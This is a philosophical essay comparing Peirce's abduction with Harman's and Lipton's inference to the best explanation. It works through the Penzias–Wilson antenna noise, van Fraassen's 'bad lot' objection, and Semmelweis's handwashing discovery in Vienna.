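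On Peirce's principles, New York should come first because checking it only takes a turn of the antenna. Cleaning out the pigeons is more work, and checking the nuclear test requires a long wait. This order would be right even if Penzias and Wilson had thought New York the least likely source of the three. Mohammadian doesn't show that they chose the order for this reason, so the case illustrates Peirce's advice better than it shows that scientists follow it.

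All three hypotheses were wrong. In a casual conversation, Penzias and Wilson heard about work by Robert Dicke's team, who had predicted that the Big Bang would have left faint, uniform radiation throughout space. Penzias and Wilson had detected this radiation, and the discovery won them the Nobel Prize in 1978. Ranking the three hypotheses could not have led them to this explanation. Their difficulty also fits Peirce's warning about the limits of insight, since the origin of the universe is very far from anything early humans had to guess about to survive.

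### Why a high rank is no claim to truth

In *Lowell Lecture VIII* Peirce said that proposals for hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", and that testing each one takes so much time, energy and money that economy would override any other consideration in choosing between them. He could choose on grounds of economy because abduction "commits us to nothing" (CP 5.602). An inquirer who tests one hypothesis first is deciding how to use her time. For example, an antenna may be easy to turn toward New York, but that has no bearing on whether New York is causing the noise.

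Penzias and Wilson were cautious even after they had the right explanation. In their paper they left out the cosmological theory and mentioned only that Dicke's team had provided "a possible explanation". Wilson later recalled that they thought their measurement was independent of the theory and might outlast it.

Mohammadian concludes that for Peirce a higher rank means only that a hypothesis takes less time, money and energy to test. That goes slightly too far, since Peirce gave likelihood some weight, though he distrusted it because researchers who became attached to likelihoods had wasted so much effort. Still, because the ranking combines likelihood with breadth, the resources needed for testing and other factors, we cannot tell whether a hypothesis is likely just from knowing that it ranked first.

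If any part of abduction favors the truth, it is the guessing. When insight works, a hypothesis that occurs to the physicist is far more likely to be true than one drawn at random from the trillions of possible hypotheses. Where it ranks among his dozen guesses may not make it any more likely to be true.

### Forming a hypothesis and choosing one

Two years before he defined abduction as forming a hypothesis (CP 5.171), Peirce introduced his advice on economy by describing abduction as the process of choosing a hypothesis (CP 7.219). In the same paragraph he wrote that abduction is "after all, nothing but guessing". ICAR, a French research laboratory, quotes this remark in explaining that hypotheses come from a creative process. Peirce evidently saw no conflict between describing abduction as choosing and describing it as guessing.

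Yu and Zenker write that Peirce treated the generation of hypotheses, but not their selection, as an aspect of abduction. The paragraph from 1901 counts against this claim, and so do two other passages. In CP 6.525, from the same year, Peirce wrote that abduction will include "a preference for any one hypothesis over others". In a note to CP 7.220, he said that abduction "originates every proposition" and added that even careless abduction will suggest the true hypothesis in the end. He thought a correct logic serves science by getting us there at small expense.

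Their best evidence comes from 1903, when Peirce tied the logic of abduction to his pragmatism (CP 5.196–5.197). He proposed admitting any hypothesis that experiment can verify, unless there is a special reason against it, and said that no further rule of admissibility is necessary. An inquirer can apply this rule to one hypothesis at a time, without ranking it against others. Yu and Zenker accordingly hold that if someone thinks of several plausible explanations of how the pyramids were built, all of them equally qualify as results of abduction. But the rule doesn't settle which admissible hypothesis to test first, a question Peirce took up in his Lowell lectures the same year.

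Yu and Zenker also come close to conceding the point. They say that if someone finds the road wet in the morning, gasoline rain could explain it but is not a plausible explanation. They attribute this to a principle of economy, which gives an order for testing hypotheses and may exclude some of them. If that principle belongs to abduction, then abduction includes some selection. Their claim is easier to defend if it says only that Peirce, in his mature work, did not make choosing a hypothesis to believe part of abduction. That narrower claim is enough to distinguish abduction from IBE.

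### The unified reading and Magnani's challenge

On the unified reading, the physicist's dozen guesses and the ordering of Penzias and Wilson's tests belong to the same inference. Peirce had a good reason to put guessing and ranking in one theory. After describing in CP 6.530 how much tests can cost, he wrote that we would often do better to give up the search for truth unless we can trust the mind to guess right "before very many hypotheses shall have been tried". Ranking saves effort when there are a dozen hypotheses but would be hopeless with trillions, so the inquirer needs good guesses first. Even good guesses are wrong more often than right, so she also needs a way to get through the wrong ones with little effort.

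Mohammadian also argues that the pursuit reading leaves out insight. Peirce thought that discovering laws of nature takes a Galileo, a Kepler, a Faraday or a Maxwell, and he did not place even Albert Michelson, a Nobel laureate in physics, among them. Yet anyone of normal intelligence can learn to rank hypotheses by rules. Peirce never discussed insight in connection with deduction or induction, so Mohammadian infers that removing it from abduction would remove it from science altogether, although Peirce called the instinct for truth the "sheet-anchor of science" (CP 7.220).

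A defender of the pursuit reading can resist that inference. Science also depends on perception, yet seeing a needle move need not be part of an inference. Peirce himself compared insight to perception, and insight could likewise supply abduction with hypotheses from outside, just as perception supplies it with surprising facts. The defender will have more trouble with the passages in which Peirce said outright that abduction forms hypotheses.

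In The Commens Encyclopedia, Kapitan counts only the selecting as an inference, whereas Mohammadian counts the whole process as one inference with an uncontrolled phase. They disagree about what counts as an inference, and much less about what an inquirer does.

A more serious objection to the unified reading is that it divides the work too neatly between instinct and rules. Peirce favored hypotheses that "naturally recommend themselves to the mind" (CP 7.220), so instinct plays a part in ranking, and he chose among the waiters by instinct. People can also search for hypotheses deliberately, as in the example of the flashing oven clock. Mohammadian could accept this and keep the unified reading. Abduction would still include both forming and ranking hypotheses, but each would involve both instinct and deliberate thought.

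The philosopher Lorenzo Magnani goes further and argues that conjecture and evaluation are a single, inseparable process. As Yu and Zenker report his argument, infinitely many hypotheses can fit the same data, so nobody could conjecture them all and then evaluate each one. People conjecture only those that are likely to pass evaluation. Magnani concludes that Peirce's distinction between abduction and induction is therefore vague.

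Yu and Zenker reply that evaluation presupposes conjecture, but not the other way round. Suppose someone hears that two friends who had quarreled are out jogging together. "This flower smells nice" is a hopeless explanation, but she must think of it before she can reject it, and she can also think of it and suspend judgment. This shows that people can conjecture without evaluating, but it doesn't explain why, as Magnani noticed, ordinarily nobody thinks of the flower at all, just as the physicist never thinks of the empress.

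Peirce's restrictive function of insight covers this, and it does not blur the line between abduction and induction, because induction begins only with testing. Penzias and Wilson presumably never considered thousands of absurd sources for their noise, but they still had to clean the antenna to learn that the pigeons were not the cause. Ordering the tests can also be separated from guessing. A colleague who had not helped think of New York, the pigeons or the nuclear test could still have decided which to check first.

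## Harman's inference to the best explanation and its relation to abduction

Deciding which hypothesis to test first is different from deciding which one to believe. Harman's paper of January 1965, which Pablo Solari translated into Spanish as *Inferencia a la mejor explicación* (2016), is about belief, and most of it concerns induction. Harman argued that enumerative induction, the step from "all observed As are Bs" to "all As are Bs", is not a justified form of inference in its own right, and that whenever such a step is justified, it is a special case of inference to the best explanation (IBE).

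### The rule and the rigged sample

Several hypotheses would usually explain the same evidence, so Harman required that a person "be able to reject all such alternative hypotheses" before she is justified in inferring that one hypothesis is true. The premise of her inference is therefore that this hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other.

In Harman's examples, a detective puts the evidence together and decides that the butler did it, a scientist infers that atoms exist because they would explain various data, and we infer what other people are feeling from how they behave. Harman could not see how to describe such inferences as enumerative inductions, since nobody has observed a long run of atoms and extended the pattern to the next one. He admitted that he had not proved this impossible, but left the burden of proof to anyone who wanted to describe them that way. If he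 is right, people who accept enumerative induction also need another kind of non-deductive inference.

Harman argued that people who accept IBE don't need enumerative induction as a separate kind of inference. Suppose a shopper takes a handful of beans from the top of a bag and finds them all white. Whether she can conclude that the whole bag is white depends on what else she knows. If she knows that the grocer puts the best beans on top, the handful gives her much less reason to think so. In Harman's own example, the rival hypothesis is that someone is rigging the sample to make us believe that all As are Bs. The induction is justified when, given all the evidence, "all As are Bs" is a better hypothesis than rivals of this kind. Harman thought that inductive logicians had no satisfactory account of when an induction is allowed, and that IBE supplied one.

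The color of the whole bag explains why a handful from it came out all white instead of mixed. One could object that it doesn't explain what made these beans white, but Harman may not need it to.

Peirce said in 1903 that he had once mistakenly taken abduction for a variety of induction. Harman's thesis is the reverse, that induction is a variety of explanatory inference. Both views leave only one kind of reasoning besides deduction.

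### Misprints and a canceled talk

The second half of Harman's paper is about knowledge. Harman observed that a belief can be true and justified but still not be knowledge if the reasoning behind it includes a false step. In his example, he reads on the department's notice board that the philosopher Stuart Hampshire will give a paper at Princeton that evening, and infers that Hampshire will give a paper somewhere that evening. The organizers canceled the Princeton talk weeks ago, but Hampshire happens to be speaking at another university. Harman's conclusion is true, but he doesn't know it. He called the intermediate steps in an inference "lemmas" and held that all of them must be true for the conclusion to count as knowledge.

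He then applied this condition to what we learn from experts and reference books. Suppose an author writes the wrong length for a river and a printer's mistake corrects it. A reader who trusts the book has a true and justified belief about the river's length, but she doesn't know how long the river is. Harman concluded that her inference must include the lemma that the figure is on the page because an expert believed it, and not by mistake.

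According to Harman, treating the inference as IBE reveals this lemma. The reader infers that the best explanation of the printed figure is that it accurately expresses an expert's belief, and then infers that the figure is correct. We trust a witness in the same way, by inferring that he says something because he believes it, and believes it because he saw it happen. We stop trusting him when we think of another explanation, for example that he has much to gain if we believe him. If the reader's inference were an enumerative induction, she would infer the book's present accuracy from its past accuracy, without considering misprints.

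A defender of enumerative induction could add another induction, inferring from the rarity of past misprints that there is none here. But she would also have to explain why misprints matter to the reader's knowledge and the color of the binding does not. The natural answer, which is also Harman's point, is that a misprint is a rival explanation of the printed figure.

### Four criteria and a passing remark

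Harman wrote only two sentences about what makes one explanation better than another. He supposed that we consider which hypothesis is simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc (less obviously made up to fit the facts), which explains more, and so forth. He conceded that defining these considerations exactly is a problem, but said nothing more about it. *Inferring and Explaining* objects that each criterion is vague and that the criteria can conflict, because the simplest account may not be the most complete. Harman gave no way to weigh them against each other.

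Harman later pointed out in *Competition for Evidential Support* (1989) that to accept a hypothesis as the best explanation, one has to know which other hypotheses compete with it. He called how to determine this an unsolved problem for IBE. Hypotheses can compete without contradicting each other. A power cut and a prankster could both have interrupted the current to the woman's oven on the same day, yet they compete to explain why its clock is flashing. "There was a power cut" and "a storm brought down a power line" don't compete, because the storm would explain the power cut.

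Just before stating his rule, Harman wrote that IBE "corresponds approximately to what others have called 'abduction'". He listed five other names, including "the method of elimination" and "eliminative induction", but preferred his own term because he thought the others were misleading. As Yu and Zenker point out, he used the word "abduction" nowhere else in the paper. He did not cite Peirce either, and his arguments about rigged samples and misprints do not depend on the remark. The comparison is loose in any case, because a method of elimination removes candidate hypotheses instead of forming new ones.

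### The case for treating them as the same

Philosophers who identify abduction with IBE mostly do so in passing or by definition. Hacking presented IBE as an old idea that Peirce had under another name, and Josephson and Josephson used "abduction" and "inference to the best explanation" as synonyms from the start. Mohammadian observes that such writers usually give no argument for the identification. A reasonable argument would begin with Peirce's view in 1878, when he still thought that the argument for a hypothesis could lead someone to believe it.

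Whether this argument succeeds depends partly on the version of IBE. In 1988, Alan Musgrave required the best explanation to be satisfactory in its own right as well as better than its rivals. Hacking's version involves a single explanation that makes sense of something otherwise inexplicable. It fits Peirce's inference about the Turkish governor better than Harman's does, because Peirce had no rival explanation in mind. But Hacking let the reasoner conclude that the explanation is probably right, while in 1903 Peirce concluded only that there is reason to suspect it.

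Josephson and Josephson's version is further from the later Peirce's view. They listed six things to consider before accepting a conclusion, including how clearly the hypothesis beats its rivals, how serious a mistake would be, and how confident one can be that no plausible explanation has been missed. Someone who is only listing a hypothesis for testing doesn't need to settle any of these.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce never mentions a best explanation in his writings on abduction. When he wrote of preferring one hypothesis to others, he meant choosing among equally good explanations.

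### Arguments that they differ in kind

Jaakko Hintikka argued in 1998 that abduction and IBE are different because of what explaining involves. His argument, as Mohammadian reports it, has three steps:

1. Abduction forms hypotheses and is the only way to bring new ones into an inquiry, so its conclusions go beyond its premises.
2. To explain a fact, someone starts from a background theory, finds certain additional facts, and deduces the fact to be explained from the theory and the additional facts together. Neither finding the additional facts nor making the deduction goes beyond the premises.
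3. So explaining is not abductive, and IBE is a different kind of inference from abduction.

The discovery of Neptune casts doubt on the second step. Igor Douven recounts in his main entry on abduction in the Stanford Encyclopedia that nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus did not follow the orbit Newton's theory predicted for a solar system of seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an eighth planet. In Hintikka's terms, Newton's theory was the background theory and the eighth planet was the additional fact. Nobody had yet identified such a planet, so Adams and Leverrier had to guess that it was there. Hintikka called forming this kind of hypothesis abduction. Even if explaining were pure deduction, it would not follow that inferring the truth of the explanation is also deduction, because the eighth planet's ability to account for the orbit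 did not guarantee that it existed.

Gerhard Minnameier (2004) also separated abduction from IBE. He thought IBE resembled Peirce's induction, the stage at which an inquirer tests a hypothesis, whereas Hintikka thought IBE was closer to deduction.

Daniel Campos develops the comparison with induction in *On the distinction between Peirce's abduction and Lipton's Inference to the best explanation* (2011). He objects that identifying abduction with IBE conflates two forms of inference with different aims. He discusses Peter Lipton's version of IBE, published in 1991 and revised in 2004, which distinguishes the "likeliest" explanation, the one the evidence supports most strongly, from the "loveliest", the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. A conspiracy, for instance, might make sense of a long series of accidents and still be very improbable. Yu and Zenker quote Campos's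 conclusion that Lipton mixed two kinds of inference, one that generates lovely hypotheses and another that evaluates how likely they are. If so, Lipton's IBE may contain something like abduction but can't be identical to it.

Yu and Zenker make a similar point by calling abduction a mode of reasoning and IBE a method that uses several modes. They give "God built the pyramids" as an example of a hypothesis that can be used in IBE but is not abductive in Peirce's sense. Some people might consider it the best explanation by their own criteria. But Peirce required a hypothesis to have testable consequences of its own, and Yu and Zenker think this one predicts nothing that a testable, non-divine hypothesis doesn't also predict.

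These arguments work well against the claim that abduction and IBE are identical, but they don't show that the two are unrelated, since being part of a method is also a close relation. Campos nevertheless denies that abduction is even a conceptual predecessor of IBE. McAuliffe (2015), in *How did Abduction Get Confused with Inference to the Best Explanation?*, agrees and says that philosophers of science have "falsely cited" abduction as one.

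### How one could get from abduction to IBE

Mohammadian thinks both sides go too far. In his view, abduction and IBE both narrow an enormous number of conceivable explanations to a few plausible ones and then rank some hypotheses by qualities such as simplicity and scope. He finds two main differences and explains each by a development in the philosophy of science.

Unlike IBE, abduction includes a faculty for inventing hypotheses. Lipton's IBE filters candidate hypotheses by evidence and background beliefs but cannot produce new ones. Mohammadian traces this difference to Reichenbach's exclusion of discovery from philosophy, and he found that Reichenbach was thinking of Peirce when he first published his distinction between discovery and justification. In 1936 the philosopher Ernest Nagel reviewed a book in which Reichenbach used probabilities to assess theories. Nagel thought that Peirce's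 remarks on testing a theory's consequences came closer to what scientists do. Those remarks concerned what Peirce called induction, but Reichenbach misread Nagel as praising abduction. In his reply of January 1938, where the distinction first appeared in print, Reichenbach complained that Peirce had confused the psychology of discovery with the logical relation between theories and facts.

The other difference is that Peirce ranked hypotheses before testing them, while Lipton ranked those that had survived the tests. Mohammadian attributes this to underdetermination, the possibility that the evidence fits more than one theory. Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, for example, make the same predictions. Lipton expected testing to leave several candidates, so he needed a further way to choose among them. Peirce wrote in 1878 that scientists hope their investigations,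 if pushed far enough, will give "one certain solution to each question" (CP 5.407). If testing will eventually leave a single hypothesis, ranking is useful only for deciding which one to test first. Mohammadian sums up IBE as abduction minus discovery plus underdetermination.

Some scholars have suggested that Peirce's pragmatism would have dissolved the problem of underdetermination. In 1878 he held that our idea of a thing consists of its conceivable practical effects. Two theories with the same effects would then be a single theory, and a dispute between them would be an illusion. Mohammadian replies that Peirce later counted effects that nobody ever observes. On this later view, a diamond that burned up before anyone touched it was still hard, because it would have resisted scratching. Theories that fit all the present evidence equally well may therefore predict different future evidence.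 This reply doesn't cover relativity and Lorentz's theory, which agree on every prediction. Mohammadian argues that Peirce would have regarded a difference in simplicity as a real difference in such cases.

The formula is more convincing as a comparison than as a history. Mohammadian shows that Reichenbach rejected abduction, but not that Harman or Lipton arrived at IBE by modifying it, and Harman's paper starts from a different problem. The formula also leaves out that Lipton's IBE includes the deduction and testing that Peirce kept separate from abduction, as Mohammadian himself points out. Underdetermination alone does not justify using a ranking for testing as a ranking for belief, because someone faced with two equally well-tested theories could suspend judgment. To believe the simpler one, she must also assume that simplicity is a sign of truth, which Peirce did not assume when advising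 which hypothesis to test first.

### Aizawa's reply and the nerve impulse

McAuliffe blames Harman for the confusion between abduction and IBE, saying that he equated them without making clear which of Peirce's writings he meant, or whether he meant Peirce at all. He also accuses philosophers of science of taking Peirce's term, changing its meaning and using his work to give IBE a respectable pedigree. Kenneth Aizawa, who studies how scientists interpret experiments, considers this uncharitable. In *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* he answers that Harman's phrase "corresponds approximately" does not mean "equals", and that Harman was introducing a paper on induction, not writing history. Aizawa adds that one idea can be a precursor of another without being identical to it, and that many references to Peirce may be only a courtesy.

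Aizawa is right about Harman, who did not mention Peirce and so could hardly have been borrowing his prestige. The defense works less well for Hacking, who said that Peirce had the same idea. Aizawa also suggests that Harman may have had in mind Peirce's description of abduction as "adopting" an explanatory hypothesis. That is possible, but the later Peirce meant adopting it on trial, whereas Harman meant concluding that it is true.

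Aizawa (2025) also rejects what he calls a forced choice between abduction for generating hypotheses and IBE for confirming them. He thinks scientists sometimes use abduction to confirm a hypothesis, and he won't call this IBE just because Peirce scholars reserve the word "abduction" for generating hypotheses. On his view, an inference is abductive if someone draws a hypothesis from a result because the hypothesis would explain it. Whether the person has also eliminated rival hypotheses bears on whether the inference is warranted, but not on whether it is abductive.

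One of his cases is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 work on the nerve impulse. An impulse, or action potential, is a brief change in the voltage across a nerve fiber's membrane. According to Julius Bernstein's older theory, the membrane momentarily lets all kinds of ions through, which should bring the voltage to about zero. Measurements showed that the voltage overshoots zero and reverses. Hodgkin and Huxley thought that Bernstein's hypothesis could not explain the overshoot, but that flows of sodium and potassium ions through the membrane could.

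On Aizawa's account, they took this explanation as support for the sodium hypothesis without first eliminating every rival. The hypothesis may owe its present standing to a long series of later experiments that each eliminated another rival. He notes that scientists often respond to a proposed rival by calling it a good point and saying they should run an experiment to control for it. At that stage the scientists have drawn an inference from an explanation but have not yet met Harman's condition.

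Aizawa accuses some defenders of IBE of assuming that people mentally eliminate rival explanations. Gerhard Schurz described someone who sees sandal prints on an empty beach and immediately thinks that a person has walked there. Other causes are physically possible, such as cows in sandals or the radioactive decay of foot-shaped patches of sand. Schurz supposed that the mind unconsciously scans millions of remembered scenarios and brings up only the plausible ones. Aizawa asks what evidence there is for this. Someone who has never heard of radioactive decay cannot have ruled it out, even unconsciously.

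Harman said what it takes for an inference to be warranted, whereas Aizawa describes the inferences that scientists draw, warranted or not, so none of this refutes Harman. Harman could accept Aizawa's whole account of Hodgkin and Huxley and add that their first inference was not yet fully justified. Hodgkin and Huxley also compared their hypothesis with a rival, Bernstein's. Aizawa accepts that one could describe the case as IBE by giving great weight to how much each hypothesis explains and little to simplicity or plausibility. He objects only that we learn little from this description about how they reasoned.

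The case shows that "generating" and "confirming" don't cover everything people do with explanations. Hodgkin and Huxley already had their hypothesis, and the overshoot gave them some reason to believe it before they had ruled out all the alternatives. The case doesn't settle what Peirce meant by abduction, because Aizawa chose his definition to fit the science.

### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen raised a more serious problem for IBE in 1989. Douven explains it using the textbook version of the rule, which is to infer that the best of several candidate explanations for the evidence is true. The candidates are only those that someone has thought of, so the winner may be only what van Fraassen calls "the best of a bad lot". If they are all false, following the rule carefully still leads to a false conclusion.

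Penzias and Wilson had only false hypotheses before they heard of Dicke's work. They avoided a mistake because they checked each hypothesis instead of believing the most promising one.

The textbook rule is reliable only if the best possible explanation is usually among those people have proposed. Douven thinks we would be entitled to assume this only if we were predisposed to hit on the best explanation when we consider a few, and like van Fraassen, he finds it implausible that we are. Concluding only that the best candidate is "probably" true does not help, because comparing the candidates does not show how likely it is that any of them is true.

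Harman required the hypothesis to explain the evidence better than "any other hypothesis" would. If this covers every possible hypothesis, the conclusion is much safer, but nobody can check the premise, because that would require surveying explanations no one has thought of. If it covers only hypotheses that someone has proposed, people can check the premise, but van Fraassen's objection applies.

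Lipton built a partial answer into his version of the rule. Yu and Zenker quote his proviso that we infer the best of the competing explanations only if it is "good enough for us to make any inference at all". This lets a reasoner reject the whole list when even the best explanation is poor, but it doesn't help when a false hypothesis is simple and plausible and explains everything observed so far.

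Lipton also argued that van Fraassen could not consistently accept that scientists rank hypotheses reliably while doubting that they come up with true ones. Scientists use background theories to rank hypotheses, so a reliable ranking requires those theories to be more or less true. But the background theories were once hypotheses that earlier scientists thought of and ranked above their rivals. The hypotheses those scientists considered must therefore often have included one close to the truth.

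This is a good argument against anyone who accepts that scientists rank hypotheses reliably across all of science, but it gives less assurance about any particular list of hypotheses. Penzias and Wilson knew enough about antennas to compare three earthly sources of noise sensibly, but that did not make it likely that one of them was the cause. A critic can also stop accepting that the rankings are reliable.

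Finnur Dellsén argued in 2017 that "reactionary" replies, which defend IBE as it stands, leave the objection untouched. He recommended "revisionary" replies, which change the rule. A more recent paper, *On inferring explanations and inference to the best explanation*, follows this recommendation by proposing a more modest rule, "immediate explanatory inference", which is meant to capture surprisingly many, but not all, of the explanations we infer. Any such revision gives up some of Harman's ambition, since he wanted IBE to account for every justified induction.

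Another possible revision adds the candidate "something nobody has thought of" to every list. The list is then bound to contain the truth, but Harman's criteria apply only to hypotheses that someone has spelled out, and nobody can say how simple this extra candidate is or how much it explains.

Peirce credited people with insight, in effect claiming the privilege that van Fraassen denied. But he did not expect insight to reach far below the surface of nature, and Harman's example of IBE in science, hypotheses about atoms, lies well below it. So even if Peirce was right about insight, his view gives defenders of IBE little help with hypotheses in fundamental physics.

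A bad list of hypotheses also does less harm in Peirce's procedure than in Harman's. An inquirer who ranks hypotheses only to decide which to test loses time and money on a bad list, but when every test fails she knows that she needs new ideas. Someone who ranks them to decide which to believe may accept a false one and have no reason to keep looking.

IBE therefore depends on someone forming hypotheses, even if no step of IBE does so. Someone who learns that the two friends who had quarreled are now jogging together, and who thinks only of a reconciliation and a chance meeting, may reasonably find the reconciliation the better explanation. Douven mentions that they might be former business partners who still have money matters to discuss. Once she thinks of this, she may no longer be entitled to conclude that they are friends again, although reconciliation is still a better explanation than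 a chance meeting.

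## Childbed fever in Vienna: one discovery reconstructed in two ways

Mohammadian notes that Ignaz Semmelweis's research on childbed fever was Lipton's favorite example of IBE. Paavola uses the same research as the main example of how abduction leads to new ideas. Semmelweis was an obstetrician at the General Hospital in Vienna in the 1840s, when many women there died of a fever that set in hours or days after they gave birth. Nobody yet knew that bacteria caused it. Lipton and Paavola agree on most of what Semmelweis did, but they disagree about whether he was choosing among explanations or looking for one he did not yet have.

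### The two clinics

The hospital had two maternity clinics, and at first the disease killed about the same proportion of women in each, according to an 1852 report, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*. Around 1840 the government assigned medical students to train only in the first clinic and midwives only in the second. Within a few years many more women were dying in the first clinic.

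Semmelweis published his full account in 1861, translated into English as *Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1983). He wrote that the first clinic's mortality was on average three times the second's over six years, and five times in 1846. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the rates from his figures. From July 1840 to October 1846, 2,117 of the 18,793 women in the first clinic died, or 11.3 percent. This count includes deaths from other causes, but childbed fever accounted for 92 percent of deaths in the one period for which Semmelweis gave both its toll and the total.

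Which clinic a woman entered depended on the day she arrived, so the two groups of patients should have been much alike, but the comparison was not perfect. Women feared the first clinic and tried to come on the second clinic's days, and Stang and colleagues suspect that healthier women succeeded more often. On the other hand, when the fever was at its worst, the first clinic moved its sick patients to other wards, and their deaths did not appear in its records.

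### Explanations that failed

A commission in 1846 blamed foreigners, bad ventilation and dirty linen, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*. Other doctors blamed overcrowding or harmful influences in the atmosphere. In the usual retelling, Semmelweis quickly rejected both of these explanations because more women died in the first clinic, although the second had the same weather and was, if anything, more crowded.

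*Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* (Scholl, 2012) shows that Semmelweis needed more than this. Eduard Lumpe, who had also worked at the hospital, thought that atmospheric influences combined with local ones, which could differ between the clinics. Semmelweis therefore added a table showing that each calendar month had a high death rate in some years and a low one in others. To address overcrowding as a possible cause, he printed ten more tables, using monthly births as a measure of crowding. The first clinic's death rate did not rise and fall with the number of births.

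Even these arguments were not conclusive. Stang and colleagues estimate that the first clinic's death rate peaked in December at about twice its lowest level of the year. Semmelweis explained the seasonal pattern by saying that more students were present in winter and that they practiced on corpses just before the afternoon ward round, but this explanation relied on his later hypothesis. Stang and colleagues also found that more women died in crowded months in later records, which the transfers of sick women did not distort, so Semmelweis seems to have been wrong to rule out crowding.

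He tested another explanation directly. Women in the first clinic gave birth on their backs, while those in the second lay on their sides. At first this seemed to him the only material difference between the clinics, so he introduced the side position in the first. The death rate stayed the same. *Inferring and Explaining* also describes a psychological explanation that proved wrong. A priest had to walk through five wards to reach a dying woman in the first clinic, and he might have frightened the other patients on the way.

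*The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* lists three other facts Semmelweis had noticed that did not fit any of these explanations. Women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital fell ill less often than those who gave birth inside. So did women who gave birth prematurely. In the first clinic, women whose cervix took more than a day to dilate fell ill during or soon after delivery, though an equally long labor in the second clinic was not dangerous. Bad air or a crowded ward should have harmed the women from the street too, since many of them were admitted afterwards.

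### Kolletschka's wound

In early spring 1847, Semmelweis, exhausted, went to Venice for three weeks. When he came back, he learned that his friend Jakob Kolletschka, a professor who performed many autopsies, had died on March 13. A medical student had accidentally cut Kolletschka with a scalpel during an autopsy, and the wound had become infected. Doctors found changes in his body very similar to those in women who had died of childbed fever.

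Semmelweis concluded that the same thing had killed Kolletschka and the women, and that the disease was not limited to women who had given birth. The scalpel had carried matter from a corpse into Kolletschka's blood. In the first clinic, doctors and students often went straight from dissecting corpses to examining women in labor, with only a quick rinse of their hands. The midwives in the second clinic did not take part in autopsies.

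In the middle of May 1847 Semmelweis made everyone in the first clinic wash their hands in a solution of chlorinated lime. Stang and colleagues give these death rates for the clinic:

| Period | Deaths / women | Death rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 1840 – October 1846 | 2,117 / 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 – March 1847 | 75 / 1,523 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | 57 / 312 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 (washing begins) | 36 / 294 | 12.2% |
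| June 1847 – February 1849 | 122 / 6,189 | 2.0% |

In 1848, the only full calendar year of handwashing, the two clinics had the same death rate, 1.3 percent.

The second row seems to count against Semmelweis's hypothesis, because the death rate had more than halved before anyone began washing. He explained that a colleague named Breit had held his post in those months, and that Breit and his students seldom attended autopsies. Semmelweis, who dissected regularly, took the post back on March 20, and in April the death rate was the highest in the table. His hypothesis accounted for both the fall and the rise, but it also implied that he had been one of the main carriers of the disease.

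Later that year he extended the hypothesis. Deaths rose somewhat in the autumn, and he attributed this partly to two patients, one with a discharging cancer of the uterus and one with a diseased knee. He came to think that decaying matter from a living person could also cause the fever.

### Lipton's two filters

Lipton starts from every explanation that would account for the facts in some possible world, including absurd ones. As Mohammadian describes it, his first filter reduces these to a few "live options" using background beliefs and contrast. Background beliefs are why nobody in Vienna looked into astrological causes. Contrast matters because Lipton thought that when we ask for an explanation, we usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Semmelweis asked why more women died in the first clinic than in the second, so anything that was the same in both, such as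 the food, could not be the answer.

The second filter is to work out which observations would distinguish the live options, and then make them. If delivery position had been the cause, changing it in the first clinic should have lowered the death rate to the second clinic's level. It did not, but handwashing did. If several explanations survive both filters, Lipton ranks them by how "lovely" they are, meaning how much understanding they would give if true. He counts simplicity, precision, breadth, and supplying a mechanism among the features that make an explanation lovely.

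The hypothesis of cadaveric matter is very lovely. It explains the difference between the clinics and also the danger of a long labor, since Semmelweis estimated that a woman who spent three days in the first stage was examined at least thirty times. Women who had given birth in the street were of little use for teaching, so students had less reason to examine them. The hypothesis also fits the hospital's earlier history. The yearly death rate was typically below 1 percent before the hospital introduced pathological anatomy in 1823, and it had reached 12.1 percent by 1842. All this would make the hypothesis attractive even if it were false, but the fall in deaths after May 1847 made it likely.

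Lipton's central claim is that loveliness helps us judge likeliness. He called explanatory considerations "an important guide to judgments of likeliness", as quoted in *Against Inference to the Best Explanation*. The Vienna case illustrates this poorly if the handwashing trial had already left only one candidate explanation, because then there were no rivals to rank.

However, Lipton also gave explanation a role in interpreting the trial. The trial showed that washing saved lives, but nobody could see cadaveric matter on a doctor's hands. Scholl points out that the result could also have been explained by the chlorine solution curing the women when the doctors touched them. Lipton argued that we believe in the invisible matter because its presence or absence would explain the change in the death rate. Scholl replies that Semmelweis could smell the matter and did not rely on explanatory merit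 to settle the question. Semmelweis also experimented on animals to confirm his view directly. According to Stang and colleagues, he produced the disease in some rabbits but could not say why others stayed healthy.

### Where the hypothesis enters

Lipton said his account "sheds some light on the context of discovery" because an explanation has to cite a difference, which greatly restricts what can count as a candidate. Mohammadian objects that restricting a list of candidates is different from producing it.

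That is slightly unfair to Lipton. Semmelweis seems to have got the idea about delivery position by looking for a difference between the clinics, so the contrast helped him generate a hypothesis as well as eliminate some. But it had not led him to the right one. The autopsies were another difference, and a conspicuous one to Semmelweis, who regularly performed them, yet during his first months in the post he had no idea why so many women were dying. Two clinics differ in countless ways, and looking for a difference doesn't show which ones to take seriously.

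Campos concedes more to Lipton than Mohammadian does. He finds both generating and evaluating in Lipton's IBE, and distinguishes abduction from it as the in-depth account of generating. A Brazilian article, *A distinção entre abdução e inferência da melhor explicação* (2021), takes this to be only a partial distinction and argues for a complete one. Who is right makes little difference to the Vienna case, because on either view the filters need a supply of hypotheses and mostly leave unexplained where those hypotheses come from. *Inferring and Explaining*, which retells the case as IBE, has the same gap. It lists the autopsies, the hasty rinsing of hands and the details of Kolletschka's death as new data, then reports only that they led to a completely new theory.

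### Paavola's reconstruction

The philosopher Carl Hempel used the case in 1966 to illustrate the hypothetico-deductive method, in which a scientist proposes a hypothesis, deduces predictions from it and tests them. Paavola credits Lipton with showing, against Hempel, that observations guided Semmelweis's search from the start. But he denies that Semmelweis was basically choosing the best of several explanations. On his account, Semmelweis used clues and provisional restrictions to look for new explanations, and produced them one at a time until he found one that reduced the deaths and plausibly explained the disease.

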